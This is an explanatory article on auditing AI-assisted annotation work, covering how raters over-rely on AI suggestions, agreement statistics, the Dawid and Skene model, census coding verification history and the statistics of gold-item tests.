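# Quality control and accuracy auditing of AI-assisted annotation workforces

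## What an audit of assisted raters has to measure

Quality control of AI-assisted annotation is how companies and researchers check labels that people produce with the help of an AI system. A *rater* is anyone an organization pays to label data or judge the output of an AI system, whether their job title is annotator, contractor, crowdworker or reviewer. An *assistant* is an AI system whose output the rater sees or consults while labeling. An auditor of assisted work has to find out how often a rater is wrong, as with unassisted work, and also whether the rater judged the item at all.

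### Who the raters are and what they see

The workforce ranges from crowdworkers, who take short tasks through platforms such as Prolific, to the programmers, legal experts, investment bankers and journalists whom brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier recruit for AI companies (Bianet, *Humans in the machine*). A single project for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*.

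*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such project, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that a reviewer summarizes what the user wanted, then scores several versions of the reply from one to seven. The reviewers look for things like flattery, overuse of emojis and failure to answer the question. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* says that they flag obvious factual mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and that one complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. So even without an AI assistant, auditing this work requires someone to decide which score is right. The label an auditor scores a rater against is called the *reference label*, and it can itself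 be wrong.

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, divide raters' work into annotation (adding labels to existing material), production (writing new text) and evaluation (judging or comparing what people or machines have produced). Labeled examples mostly become training data. Comparisons of chatbot answers are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers that raters prefer, so if raters consistently prefer the wrong kind of answer, the model learns to produce it. Other labels go into evaluation sets, where errors misstate how good a system is. If the system being tested also supplied the raters' suggestions, these errors tend to inflate its score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that models scored much higher against labels from raters who saw AI suggestions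 than against labels from an unaided crowd.

Assistants differ in how much of the answer they show the rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of raters who check facts in chatbot answers, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) could switch several layers of output on and off: search results, selected quotations from web pages, reasoning, a verdict, and a confidence score. A simpler arrangement is to propose a label before the rater decides, which is called a *suggestion* or pre-annotation. In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) built a tool of this kind for teams in Singapore that evaluate their own AI applications. Reviewers see a candidate label from an AI judge but have to pick a label from the list themselves, because a choice between only approving and rejecting might encourage them to approve suggestions without checking them.

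A *critique* is text in which the assistant points out supposed flaws in the answer under review. OpenAI gave contractors critiques as pre-filled drafts of their own reviews. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that the contractors commonly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

### Permitted and forbidden assistance

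These are all cases of *permitted assistance*, in which the operation supplies the assistant and records what it displayed. *Forbidden assistance* is AI use that the operation bans and the rater hides. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the use of language models to complete projects, and contractors have lost work over it. Operations ban AI use because the client is paying for human judgment and could get a chatbot's opinion without hiring anyone.

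When an operation permits an AI assistant, the danger is that raters will trust it too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the risk that a rater who receives the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of having a person there. An auditor can check for this directly because the log contains both the assistant's proposal and the rater's response. If the operation forbids AI, raters may use it secretly, and the auditor has only the finished label, with no log to show whether the rater consulted an AI system, which one, or what it returned.

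*Copying* means reporting the assistant's conclusion without judging the item oneself. A rater can copy a permitted suggestion as easily as the output of a banned chatbot.

### Two error rates

When the log exists, two facts describe what happened on each item: whether the assistant was right and whether the rater accepted its output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) arranges them in a two-by-two table.

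| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accepts | correct | undercorrection |
| Rater rejects | overcorrection | correct |

*Undercorrection* is accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and *overcorrection* is rejecting it when it is right. As rates, they have different denominators:

$$u = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad o = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

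The literature on decisions with AI advice has names for the same two errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls it over-reliance when people accept incorrect advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice.

The table does not record the rater's final label. The auditor needs it when there are more than two possible labels, because a rater can then replace one wrong label with another. The table also omits the rater's own view before the suggestion appeared, so it cannot show whether a rater who accepted a wrong suggestion gave up a correct opinion or would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates these cases by recording an initial decision and counting how often it changed after the advice, which requires a second judgment on every item. Jain and colleagues instead use unaided raters as the baseline.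 They count over-reliance only where assisted raters do worse than unaided ones on the items that the AI got wrong.

An auditor can fit a critique into the table by treating it as a verdict of "flawed" if it points out a flaw and "sound" if it doesn't. The critique can then miss a real flaw or allege a false one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) gives figures on both errors for an AI checker that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker alleged (83.2%). In a separate test, it found 60.0% of 90 deliberately inserted mistakes.

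A rater can check a false allegation by looking at the passage it points to, but nothing on the screen marks a missed flaw, so the rater can catch it only by reading the answer as if there were no assistant. Longer critiques are harder to score because they can contain both true and false comments. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors rate separately whether a critique caught a particular bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. If the assistant flags a flawed answer for a flaw that the answer does not have, the two-by-two table still counts the verdict as a success.

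### A worked example

Suppose raters mark 1,000 chatbot answers as sound or flawed, and 200 are flawed. An assistant critiques each answer. It catches 160 of the flawed answers (80%), misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 sound ones (10%). It is therefore right on 880 items and wrong on 120, the *assistant-error items*. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes for now that the reference labels are perfect.

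Three hypothetical raters each label the same 1,000 answers, 200 of which are flawed. The copier always reports the assistant's verdict and scores 88%. The unaided rater never sees the assistant's verdicts, catches 75% of the flawed answers (150), passes 85% of the sound ones (680), and scores 83%. The checking rater sees the assistant's verdicts, corrects half of its 120 errors (60), and overturns 2.5% of its 880 correct verdicts (22), which gives 880 − 22 + 60 = 918 correct labels, or 91.8%.

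| Rater | Correct on the 880 items where the assistant is right | Correct on the 120 assistant-error items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 880 | 0 | 88.0% |
| Unaided rater | 732 | 98 | 83.0% |
| Checking rater | 858 | 60 | 91.8% |

The split in the middle row assumes that the unaided rater's mistakes are independent of the assistant's, both among flawed answers and among sound ones. Real mistakes probably overlap more, since some items are hard for everybody. In the study by Jain and colleagues, on 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. The total of 83% does not depend on the assumption.

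If $a$ is the assistant's accuracy, a rater who sees its verdicts has an accuracy of

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)(1-u)$$

For the copier, $u = 1$ and $o = 0$, so the formula reduces to $a$. Deferring scores so well because the assistant is right about seven times as often as it is wrong. In the example, each percentage point of overcorrection therefore loses 8.8 correct labels, while each point of undercorrection loses only 1.2. If the checking rater, who corrects 60 errors, also overturned 60 of the assistant's correct labels (6.8% of them), their score would fall to the copier's.

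An operation that ranked its raters by accuracy would therefore keep the copier and might well dismiss the unaided rater, who did the work honestly. But the copier adds nothing, because the operation already had the assistant's 1,000 labels. Similarly, Raees and Papangelis point out that people who follow a highly accurate AI system's advice on every decision can perform well while merely complying with it.

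A rater who copies the assistant and a rater who checks flawlessly give identical answers on the 880 items the assistant got right. A rater who changes a few of those correct answers is evidently not copying, but the changes are mistakes and therefore poor evidence of careful checking. Only the 120 items the assistant got wrong can distinguish copying from checking, and a random batch of 50 answers contains six of them on average.

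On 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers, the AI rater of Jain and colleagues was right 87.7% of the time, while individual unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, after the pool had had more practice, the unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time. A pass mark of 85% would have admitted a rater who simply copied the AI's answers and failed the average honest rater in both waves. The same problem arises with a rater who secretly pastes items into a chatbot of similar accuracy, except that the auditor also doesn't know which items that chatbot gets wrong.

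### The rater, the label and the dataset

Audits often merge the questions of whether a rater is careful, whether a label is correct, and how accurate the whole dataset is. The survey of methods by Klie and colleagues groups control questions, agreement and error rates under the single heading of quality estimation. The three questions need different evidence, though, and the answer to one can be good when the answer to another is bad.

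The copier's 880 correct labels do not show that the copier was careful. Operations can test raters for carefulness in several ways. A *gold item* is an item with a reference label, which the operation mixes unmarked into a rater's work to score the rater. A *planted flaw* is an error deliberately put into an item so that the auditor can see who finds it. Tests for copying check whether a rater's answers follow an AI system more closely than independent work would. A poor result on any of these tests may still come from how the work is arranged rather than from the rater. Controlled experiments randomly assign raters to different forms of assistance or to none, and so measure how the assistance itself affects the labels.

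The checking rater is reasonably careful but still leaves 82 wrong labels, and the overall score of 91.8% doesn't show which ones they are. *Adjudication*, a further judgment that settles a disagreement, here between the rater and the assistant, can find some of them. The rater rejects 82 of the assistant's verdicts, 60 rightly and 22 wrongly. A perfect adjudicator who reviewed all these disputes would correct the 22 wrong rejections. The other 60 wrong labels would remain, because the rater and the assistant agree on them, so these items never reach the adjudicator.

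Even widely used datasets can have a low proportion of correct labels. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a standard collection for recognizing names in text; 23.9% in TACRED, which records relations between named things; and up to 30% in GoEmotions, which labels the feelings expressed in short texts. An overall rate also doesn't show the direction of the errors. The copier labeled 240 answers as flawed when only 200 were, so a company that used those labels to estimate how often its chatbot fails would get 24% instead of 20%.

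Agreement statistics measure how much more often raters give the same label than they would by chance. As Beck and colleagues point out, agreement may overstate quality when several raters have seen the same suggestions. If two raters copy the same 1,000 suggestions and 120 are wrong, they agree on every answer, including the 120 errors. In *blind relabeling*, someone labels a random sample again without seeing the assistant's output or the first label, so neither can influence the new label.

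## Agreement between raters, up to 2010

An auditor needs reference labels to score a rater, and many operations have none. Producing them takes scarce experts who are better at the task than the raters. Harris and French (1980) had six experts, each available for two weeks, for *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*, which examined how coders at the U.S. National Center for Health Statistics turned causes of death into numerical codes. Lyberg (1986) writes in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that experts can also disagree so much that an office has to define the true code as the one most of them choose.

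It is cheaper to give the same item to two ordinary raters and compare their labels. If they work independently and agree, the simplest explanation is usually that their answer is right.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items that both raters label the same}}{\text{all items that both raters label}}$$

Raters can reach high percent agreement by luck. In the example from the first section, 200 of the 1,000 answers are flawed. Suppose two raters read nothing and each flag a random 20% of the answers. On average, they both pass 64% of the answers and both flag 4%, so they agree on 68%.

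Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which the first rater gives label $k$, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if the two raters' labels were independent. For the two random raters, $P_e$ is also 68%, so kappa is 0. Raters who always agree have a kappa of 1.

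Kappa compares two raters who have labeled the same items. In most labeling operations there are many raters, and each covers only part of the material. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, can handle this because it pools all the labels and compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement in the whole pool:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j}\delta(l_{ui}, l_{uj}) \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c\sum_k n_c\,n_k\,\delta(c,k)$$

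Item $u$ has $m_u$ labels, and items with only one label are excluded. The total number of labels is $n$, and label $c$ occurs $n_c$ times. The function $\delta$ sets how much a disagreement counts. It is 0 for identical labels and 1 for "sound" against "flawed". For scores from one to seven, an auditor can use the squared difference, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36.

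### The Dawid and Skene model

Kappa and alpha don't show which of two disagreeing raters is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for patient records, where several people may record different answers and the true answer is unknown. Its model estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together.

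Every rater gets a confusion matrix, whose entry $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ reports label $l$ when the true label is $k$. The unaided rater in the first section catches 75% of flawed answers and passes 85% of sound ones, so that rater's matrix is:

| | Reports "flawed" | Reports "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Truly flawed | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Truly sound | 0.15 | 0.85 |

The auditor has neither the true labels nor the matrices, so the method starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations. One fills in the matrices by counting, using the current estimates of the true labels. The other updates those estimates, using the matrices to decide how much weight to give each rater's label.

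The probability $T_{ik}$ that item $i$ has the true label $k$ usually starts as the share of raters who chose $k$. If two of three raters call an answer flawed, the probability that its true label is "flawed" starts at two thirds.

The *maximization step* computes the matrices, and the share $p_k$ of items with each true label, as though these probabilities were correct:

$$\pi^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,[\,l_{ij} = l\,]}{\sum_i T_{ik}} \qquad p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ik}$$

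The bracket equals 1 if rater $j$ gave item $i$ the label $l$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of items. (The formula assumes that every rater labels every item.)

The *expectation step* then uses the matrices to recompute the probability of each true label:

$$T_{ik} = \frac{p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}}{\sum_q p_q \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{q\,l_{ij}}}$$

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure. It is still in use. The labeling platform Toloka distributes a version, and its *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents the same two steps.

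Suppose that the current matrices put three raters at 80% accuracy, that half the answers are flawed, and that two raters call an answer flawed while the third calls it sound. The probability that it is flawed is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.8$$

In the next maximization step, the lone dissenter is charged with 0.8 of an error and each of the other two with 0.2.

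The expectation step multiplies the raters' probabilities together. This is valid only if raters err independently given the true label, so that when an answer is flawed, one rater missing the flaw does not make another more likely to miss it. Each matching label then counts as new evidence. If two raters copied their labels from the same assistant, the model counts one piece of evidence twice.

### What copying does to the numbers

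A modified version of the example shows how large the effect is. In this version, 500 of the 1,000 answers are flawed. The assistant and every rater correctly judge 80% of the flawed answers and 80% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are independent when they judge for themselves.

Two raters who work alone are both right on 64% of the items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, which makes kappa (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.36. The two random raters also agreed on 68% of the items, but their kappa was 0.

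If each rater independently copies the assistant on a random half of the items, both copy on a quarter of the items and always agree there. On the other three quarters they agree 68% of the time, as before. Overall agreement is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76%, and kappa rises to 0.52. If both raters copy the assistant on every item, agreement is 100%.

For three raters of each kind, the table also shows how often their majority label is right and the accuracy that the Dawid and Skene model would estimate for each rater, given enough items.

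| Each rater copies | Agreement of two raters | Kappa | True accuracy of each rater | Accuracy of the majority of three | Accuracy the model estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 89.6% | 80% |
| A random half | 76% | 0.52 | 80% | 84.8% | 86% |
| Everything | 100% | 1 | 80% | 80.0% | 100% |

As copying increases, agreement rises and the majority label gets worse, because three raters who copy the assistant repeat its mistakes instead of correcting some of one another's. The last column follows from the assumption that raters are independent. With balanced classes, independent raters of accuracy $a$ have a kappa of $(2a-1)^2$, so the model's estimate of accuracy is in effect $(1+\sqrt{\kappa})/2$.

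A team that mixes copiers and independent raters is worse for the honest rater. Suppose two raters copy everything, a third works alone, and all three are right 80% of the time. After the first maximization step, the model estimates each copier's accuracy at 89% and the honest rater's at 79%. After the second step, the estimates are 98% and 69%, and they settle at 100% and 68%.

The honest rater disagrees with the copiers on 320 items and is right on half of them. The model counts all 320 as the honest rater's errors, so an operation that dismissed its lowest-scoring rater would again lose the honest one. The model also assigns a probability of 100% to each of the assistant's 200 wrong labels, so its confidence scores would not help an auditor find them.

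Adding independent raters to each item can bring the estimates closer to the truth, but the auditor would first have to know which raters are independent. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, score raters on the agreement that remains after accounting for an AI system's answers.

### Checkers who see the first answer

Statistical offices had the same problem with human checkers decades earlier. A census office employs some coders to turn written answers such as "brain surgeon" into numbers, and others to check those numbers. In *dependent verification*, the checker sees the first coder's number and decides whether to change it. In *independent verification*, one or more other coders assign a number without seeing the first one, and a rule such as majority vote determines the final number.

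In George Minton's 1969 study of U.S. data processing, cited by Harris and French, dependent checkers caught 97% of the errors on punched cards in 1950, when they only had to confirm the keystrokes. For the 1960 census, they caught 50% of the errors in general coding and only 30% in industry and occupation coding. Checkers went along with the first answer more often when the task needed more judgment.

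Lyberg describes a similar study of the 1965 Swedish census. Three skilled coders independently recoded a sample, and their majority served as the reference label. In one subsample, the first coders made 19 errors in recording people's relationship to the head of their household, and dependent checking reduced these to 9, a drop of 53%. For industry, a harder variable with a three-digit code, dependent checking reduced errors from 80 to 53, a drop of 34%. Lyberg thinks these figures probably make dependent checking look somewhat worse than it was, because a coder could be counted as wrong despite agreeing with one of the three skilled coders. Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that dependent checkers leave half of the errors unchanged.

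Harris and French ran the most detailed comparison, on 8,973 death certificates from 1974. An expert who worked without seeing anyone else's answers provided the best estimate of the first coders' error rate, 4.27%, or 1,180 wrong codes. Dependent checkers caught 811 of these and missed 369, an undercorrection rate of 31%. They also marked 357 correct codes as errors, an overcorrection rate of about 1.3%. Because the misses and false alarms nearly canceled out, the checkers' estimate of the error rate, 4.24%, was almost exactly right even though they had misjudged hundreds of codes.

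Even the 31% probably overstates the checkers' usual performance, because they knew researchers would review their work and nobody was timing them. In 1973, by contrast, the Center had paid cash awards for high volume, and a checker had to retype a record only when changing it. When the Center moved from dependent to independent checking in 1974, the measured error rate rose from 2.5% to 3.2%, although the staff and instructions were almost the same. Harris and French also describe a 1959 study by A. J. McKeon in which undetected errors fell by more than half once checkers learned that someone was planting errors in their work.

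Coders who verify independently aren't influenced by the first answer, but their mistakes can still be correlated. The Center's standard procedure was to have two more coders code a tenth of each batch and to accept any code that two of the three entered. If all three had an error rate of 4.27% and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right in at least 95% of two-to-one splits, but the expert agreed with the majority in only about 80%. The expert's own mistakes may explain some of that gap, but some of it must come from certificates that many coders misinterpret in the same way.

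Lyberg repeats an example of this in which one instruction tells coders to enter 111 for a certain diagnosis. A later instruction tells them to change it to 123 if the certificate also lists a second diagnosis. If two coders stop reading after the first instruction, both enter 111, and the careful coder who enters 123 is outvoted and marked wrong. The first two coders worked separately, but their shared mistake affects the majority vote as if one had copied the other.

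The death certificate study also shows how many errors a review of disagreements alone would miss. One expert, who had access to two coders' work, coded every certificate. Judged against the expert's codes, the first coder had an error rate of 4.11%, or 3.05% if only the codes on which the two coders disagreed are counted. So about a quarter of the first coder's errors were in codes that both coders had entered.

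Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification by 1986. The office had not used this method throughout the 1970 census because the method cost more and took longer.

### Pre-annotation in language data

Pre-annotation is dependent verification with a program as the first coder. Beck and colleagues make this connection explicitly, using an account of survey coding that Lyberg and colleagues published in 2012. The account gives four reasons why a checker accepts a wrong answer, none of which requires the first coder to be human. People avoid mental effort, judge by rules of thumb, go easier on a source they like or trust, and look for a reason why an odd answer might be right because they expect answers to follow some logic.

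According to Beck and colleagues' summary of Fort and Sagot (2010), errors in pre-annotated language data are more systematic, while the errors of people who label from scratch are more random. Suppose a program for finding names in text labels every "Washington" as a place. People correcting its output will tend to miss the error wherever the name refers to the president, whereas people labeling from scratch will make scattered mistakes.

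The two datasets could have the same error rate, but comparing two raters exposes most scattered errors, because the raters rarely make them on the same words. If both raters started from the program's output, the comparison exposes few of the errors that came from it. Scattered errors also tend to cancel out in totals, but Lyberg warns that systematic errors can seriously distort them. A model trained on the data would learn the mistake about Washington as a rule.

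This makes it hard to judge the studies that found pre-annotated data to be good. Beck and colleagues point out that such studies often measured quality by agreement, citing work by Lingren and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. The data in those studies may have been excellent, but agreement alone can't establish that, because raters who copy the same suggestions also agree. In experiments published in 2025, researchers measured how much suggestions inflate agreement.

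### What agreement can still detect

Agreement exposes a rater who clicks at random. With two balanced labels, such a rater agrees with anybody on half the items, so kappa is 0, and the rows of the rater's confusion matrix in the Dawid and Skene model are identical. Kappa also exposes a rater who gives every item the same label. If 20% of the answers are flawed, someone who marks everything "sound" agrees with a perfect rater 80% of the time, but kappa is 0. *Deep learning from crowds* reports that Ipeirotis and colleagues proposed in 2010 to reduce each worker's estimated error rates to a single quality score, which an operation could use to remove low-scoring workers.

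Low agreement across the whole team often suggests a problem with the guidelines. In the death certificate study, the three coders were unanimous on 92% of codes when both experts saw only one acceptable way to code the certificate, but on less than 75% when at least one expert listed alternatives. Lyberg reports that coders alone caused only about 24% of the industry coding errors in a Swedish labor survey. Most of the others came from the list of codes or the aids that coders used to apply it.

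For the 1975 census, Statistics Sweden merged occupation categories that coders could not distinguish using people's answers, such as tailors and dressmakers, or chemists and physicists. Retraining the coders would not have solved this problem. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in 1970 to almost 8%. The 1975 census also had fewer variables to code, which may explain part of the drop.

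A month-to-month fall in a rater's agreement with colleagues can also reveal drift, which is a gradual change in how the rater applies the guidelines. But the warning can come late. Lyberg says that offices using independent verification tended to notice a coder's decline only after some time, because feedback was slow. If all the raters drift together, for example because they follow an assistant that the operation has just updated, agreement doesn't fall.

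Low agreement can also reflect legitimate differences of opinion. In the death certificate study, the experts often disagreed about which certificates had more than one acceptable coding. At least one expert thought so for 684 of the 8,973 certificates, but both did for only 114. Zhang and colleagues note that some labeling work, such as ranking chatbot answers by preference or judging whether a comment is toxic, depends on subjective views. On such work, a rater with low agreement may simply hold a minority view, and an operation that pays raters to conform will train them out of that view or lose the people who hold it.

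An unpopular answer is harder to defend as an opinion when the question is factual. If two raters disagree about whether a program crashes, at least one of them is wrong. For questions between fact and opinion, an auditor can ask the same rater again. In the Swedish census research, three coders coded the same material twice, three weeks apart, without looking back at their first codes. A rater who gives the same unpopular answer both times probably means it, though they may have misread the guidelines the same way twice. If the answer changes, it's hard to defend as an opinion. Lyberg mentions cases in which coders changed more than 10% of their own codes on the second attempt.

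## Gold items on labeling platforms, from 2008

Comparing two raters' labels doesn't reveal a mistake they both made. A gold item can, because its reference label comes from another source. According to Checco, Bates and Demartini's *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Kittur, Chi and Suh proposed in 2008 to add verifiable questions to subjective tasks, designed so that answering them correctly takes as much effort as doing the whole task. By 2020, gold items were the most common quality check in paid crowdsourcing.

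### Making and inserting gold items

Gold items are expensive because experts usually write the reference labels, and the operation then pays raters to answer questions whose answers it already has. A University of Sheffield course on crowdsourcing suggests collecting gold items from pilot studies with volunteers. Checco and colleagues describe 2011 work in which Oleson and colleagues generated "programmatic gold" semi-automatically from seed items written by hand. In a patent application Google filed in 2012, Dai and Brydon describe a system that monitors raters' responses to ordinary items and turns some of those items into gold.

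Turning raters' ordinary answers into gold items is risky if the raters have seen an assistant's verdicts. If several raters copy the assistant and their unanimous answers become reference labels, any item the assistant got wrong could become a gold item with the wrong label, and later raters would lose points for judging it correctly. The labels for such gold items should therefore come from raters who work without the assistant.

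Checco and colleagues, following Oleson and colleagues, list the requirements for a gold set. It should be small, to save money. Raters should rarely or never see the same gold item twice. The items should have unambiguous answers and resemble the rest of the work, and the possible answers should be about equally common so that raters don't expect one of them. Meeting all of these requirements except small size takes a fairly large set made for the particular job.

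Balancing the answers also changes the scores. Only a fifth of the real work is flawed, so on a gold set that is half flawed and half sound, the unaided rater would score 80% instead of 83%, and the copier 85% instead of 88%. To recover the original figures, an auditor has to weight the accuracy on each class by that class's share of the real work.

An operation can use gold items as an entry test, mix them into paid work, or do both. An entry test shows what raters can do when they know they are being tested. It can't show that a rater has since become tired, drifted from the guidelines or started using a chatbot. Gold items mixed into paid work can show this, but this approach uses up more items. Explaining a mistake teaches the rater the guidelines but also reveals which item was gold, so feedback uses up items too. One compromise is to explain mistakes during the entry test and report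 only an overall score afterwards.

There is no standard for what share of items should be gold. Dai and Brydon claim that their system can find the best percentage for a given task. In 2018, El Maarry and Balke, cited by Checco and colleagues, proposed giving reliable raters fewer gold items. AI developers don't have a common practice either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement between raters and agreement with the designers' own gold labels as two possible ways to validate preference data. It found that developers make such design choices very differently and often explain them only partly or not at all.

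### What fifty random gold items can show

If a rater labels $k$ of $n$ gold items correctly, the estimate of their accuracy is $\hat p = k/n$. When the items are a random sample of the work and the rater treats them like any others, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. An approximate 95% interval for the true accuracy, with $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

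For 44 correct out of 50, the interval runs from 76% to 94%, which includes the true accuracy of all three raters in the example. With 440 correct out of 500, it narrows to between 85% and 91%.

Most operations need a decision as well as an estimate. If an operation excludes everyone with fewer than $c$ correct answers, it will sometimes exclude a rater it should have kept, whose accuracy is $p_1$, and sometimes keep a rater it should have excluded, whose accuracy is $p_0$:

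$$P(\text{wrongful exclusion}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\binom{n}{k}p_1^k(1-p_1)^{n-k}$$

$$P(\text{wrongful retention}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_0^k(1-p_0)^{n-k}$$

The table gives the probability that each rater in the example passes a test of 50 random gold items.

| Pass mark | Copier (88.0%) | Unaided rater (83.0%) | Checking rater (91.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 97% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 43 of 50 | 75% | 37% | 95% |
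| 46 of 50 | 27% | 6% | 61% |

A pass mark of 43 keeps a copier three times out of four and excludes an honest unaided rater 63% of the time. Raising it to 46 excludes most copiers, but also 39% of checking raters and nearly all unaided ones.

On average, the copier would get 44 answers right and the checking rater 45.9, a gap smaller than the typical random variation in a rater's score. An auditor would need about 670 randomly chosen gold items per rater to tell the two apart by total score with a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

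Frequent testing wrongly excludes more raters. The checking rater has a 5% chance of failing a single test with a pass mark of 43, but a 46% chance of failing at least once in twelve weeks if the operation repeats the test weekly with new items. An operation can avoid much of this problem by waiting to judge raters on a running total, though it will be slower to notice when a rater gets worse.

### Gold sets built from the assistant's errors

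An auditor can choose test items instead of drawing them at random. When raters are allowed to use the assistant, the auditor runs it on a pool of items with reference labels and selects those it gets wrong. On 50 such items, the rater who copies the assistant scores 0, the rater who checks its labels averages 25, and the unaided rater averages about 41. With a pass mark of 10, the copier always fails, and the checking rater fails less than once in 100,000 tests. If the assistant's error rate is 12%, the auditor needs about 417 items with reference labels to find 50 errors.

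The auditor can get some of this information from the random set by separately scoring the items the assistant got wrong. The checking rater has only a 4.5% chance of correcting none of the assistant's errors in 50 random items, so a rater who corrects none deserves a closer look. But a random set contains only about six of these errors. The 95% interval for a rater's success rate on such items is 19% to 81% if they correct three of six, compared with 37% to 63% if they correct 25 of 50.

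A gold set also needs items that the assistant labeled correctly. If it contained only assistant errors and there were two possible labels, a rater could get a perfect score by reversing every verdict without reading anything. With 50 items of each kind, the checking rater would on average answer 48.75 of the correctly labeled items and 25 of the assistant errors correctly, or 73.75% overall. This greatly understates the rater's accuracy on real work, where only 12% of items are assistant errors.

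To correct for this, the auditor reweights the two scores by how often the assistant is right and wrong in the real work, using the accuracy formula from the first section. For the checking rater, this gives 0.88 × 0.975 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.918, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 100 random items. For the unaided rater, whose mistakes are mostly on items the assistant gets right, the reweighted estimate is less precise than the one from random items (4.7 points compared with 3.8).

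These sets go out of date when the assistant changes. Suppose an update corrects half of the assistant's 120 errors and introduces 20 new ones. The copier now scores about 25 on the 50 old assistant-error items, the same as the checking rater used to score. An auditor who still read 25 as evidence of checking would wrongly conclude that the copier was checking. The set also contains only about one of the new errors, among the 50 items that the old assistant got right.

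The overall estimate is still valid after the assistant is updated, provided that raters see the new assistant's output on the gold items and the auditor keeps the original weights. Each item the old assistant got wrong still represents 2.4 items in the real work, and each of the others represents 17.6. But to measure undercorrection again, the auditor has to run the new assistant on the whole pool, sort the items again and add enough of the ones it gets wrong. If raters are using a forbidden assistant, the auditor doesn't know which system to run.

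### How many items preference raters need

Scoring is harder when raters choose the better of two chatbot answers, because careful people can disagree about which is better. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modeled a rater who judges a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose that a careful rater prefers the first answer with probability $p$ and an expert checker prefers it with probability $p_e$. The rater then agrees with the expert with probability

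$$\frac{1 + \bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\bar c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$ over the items.

If both probabilities are 90% on every item, $\bar c$ is 0.64. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time, and one who always chooses at random agrees 50% of the time. If both probabilities are 60%, $\bar c$ falls to 0.04, and the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time. Distinguishing the careful rater from the random one with the same precision then takes roughly 256 times as many items.

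Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that, on three of four real preference datasets, an auditor would need to check 100 to 500 items per rater to reduce the two kinds of error to a reasonable level. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the best possible test and knowledge of the true preference probabilities. The fourth dataset, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer. They consider it infeasible to check a few hundred items every week for a rater who labels 1,000, because a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling.

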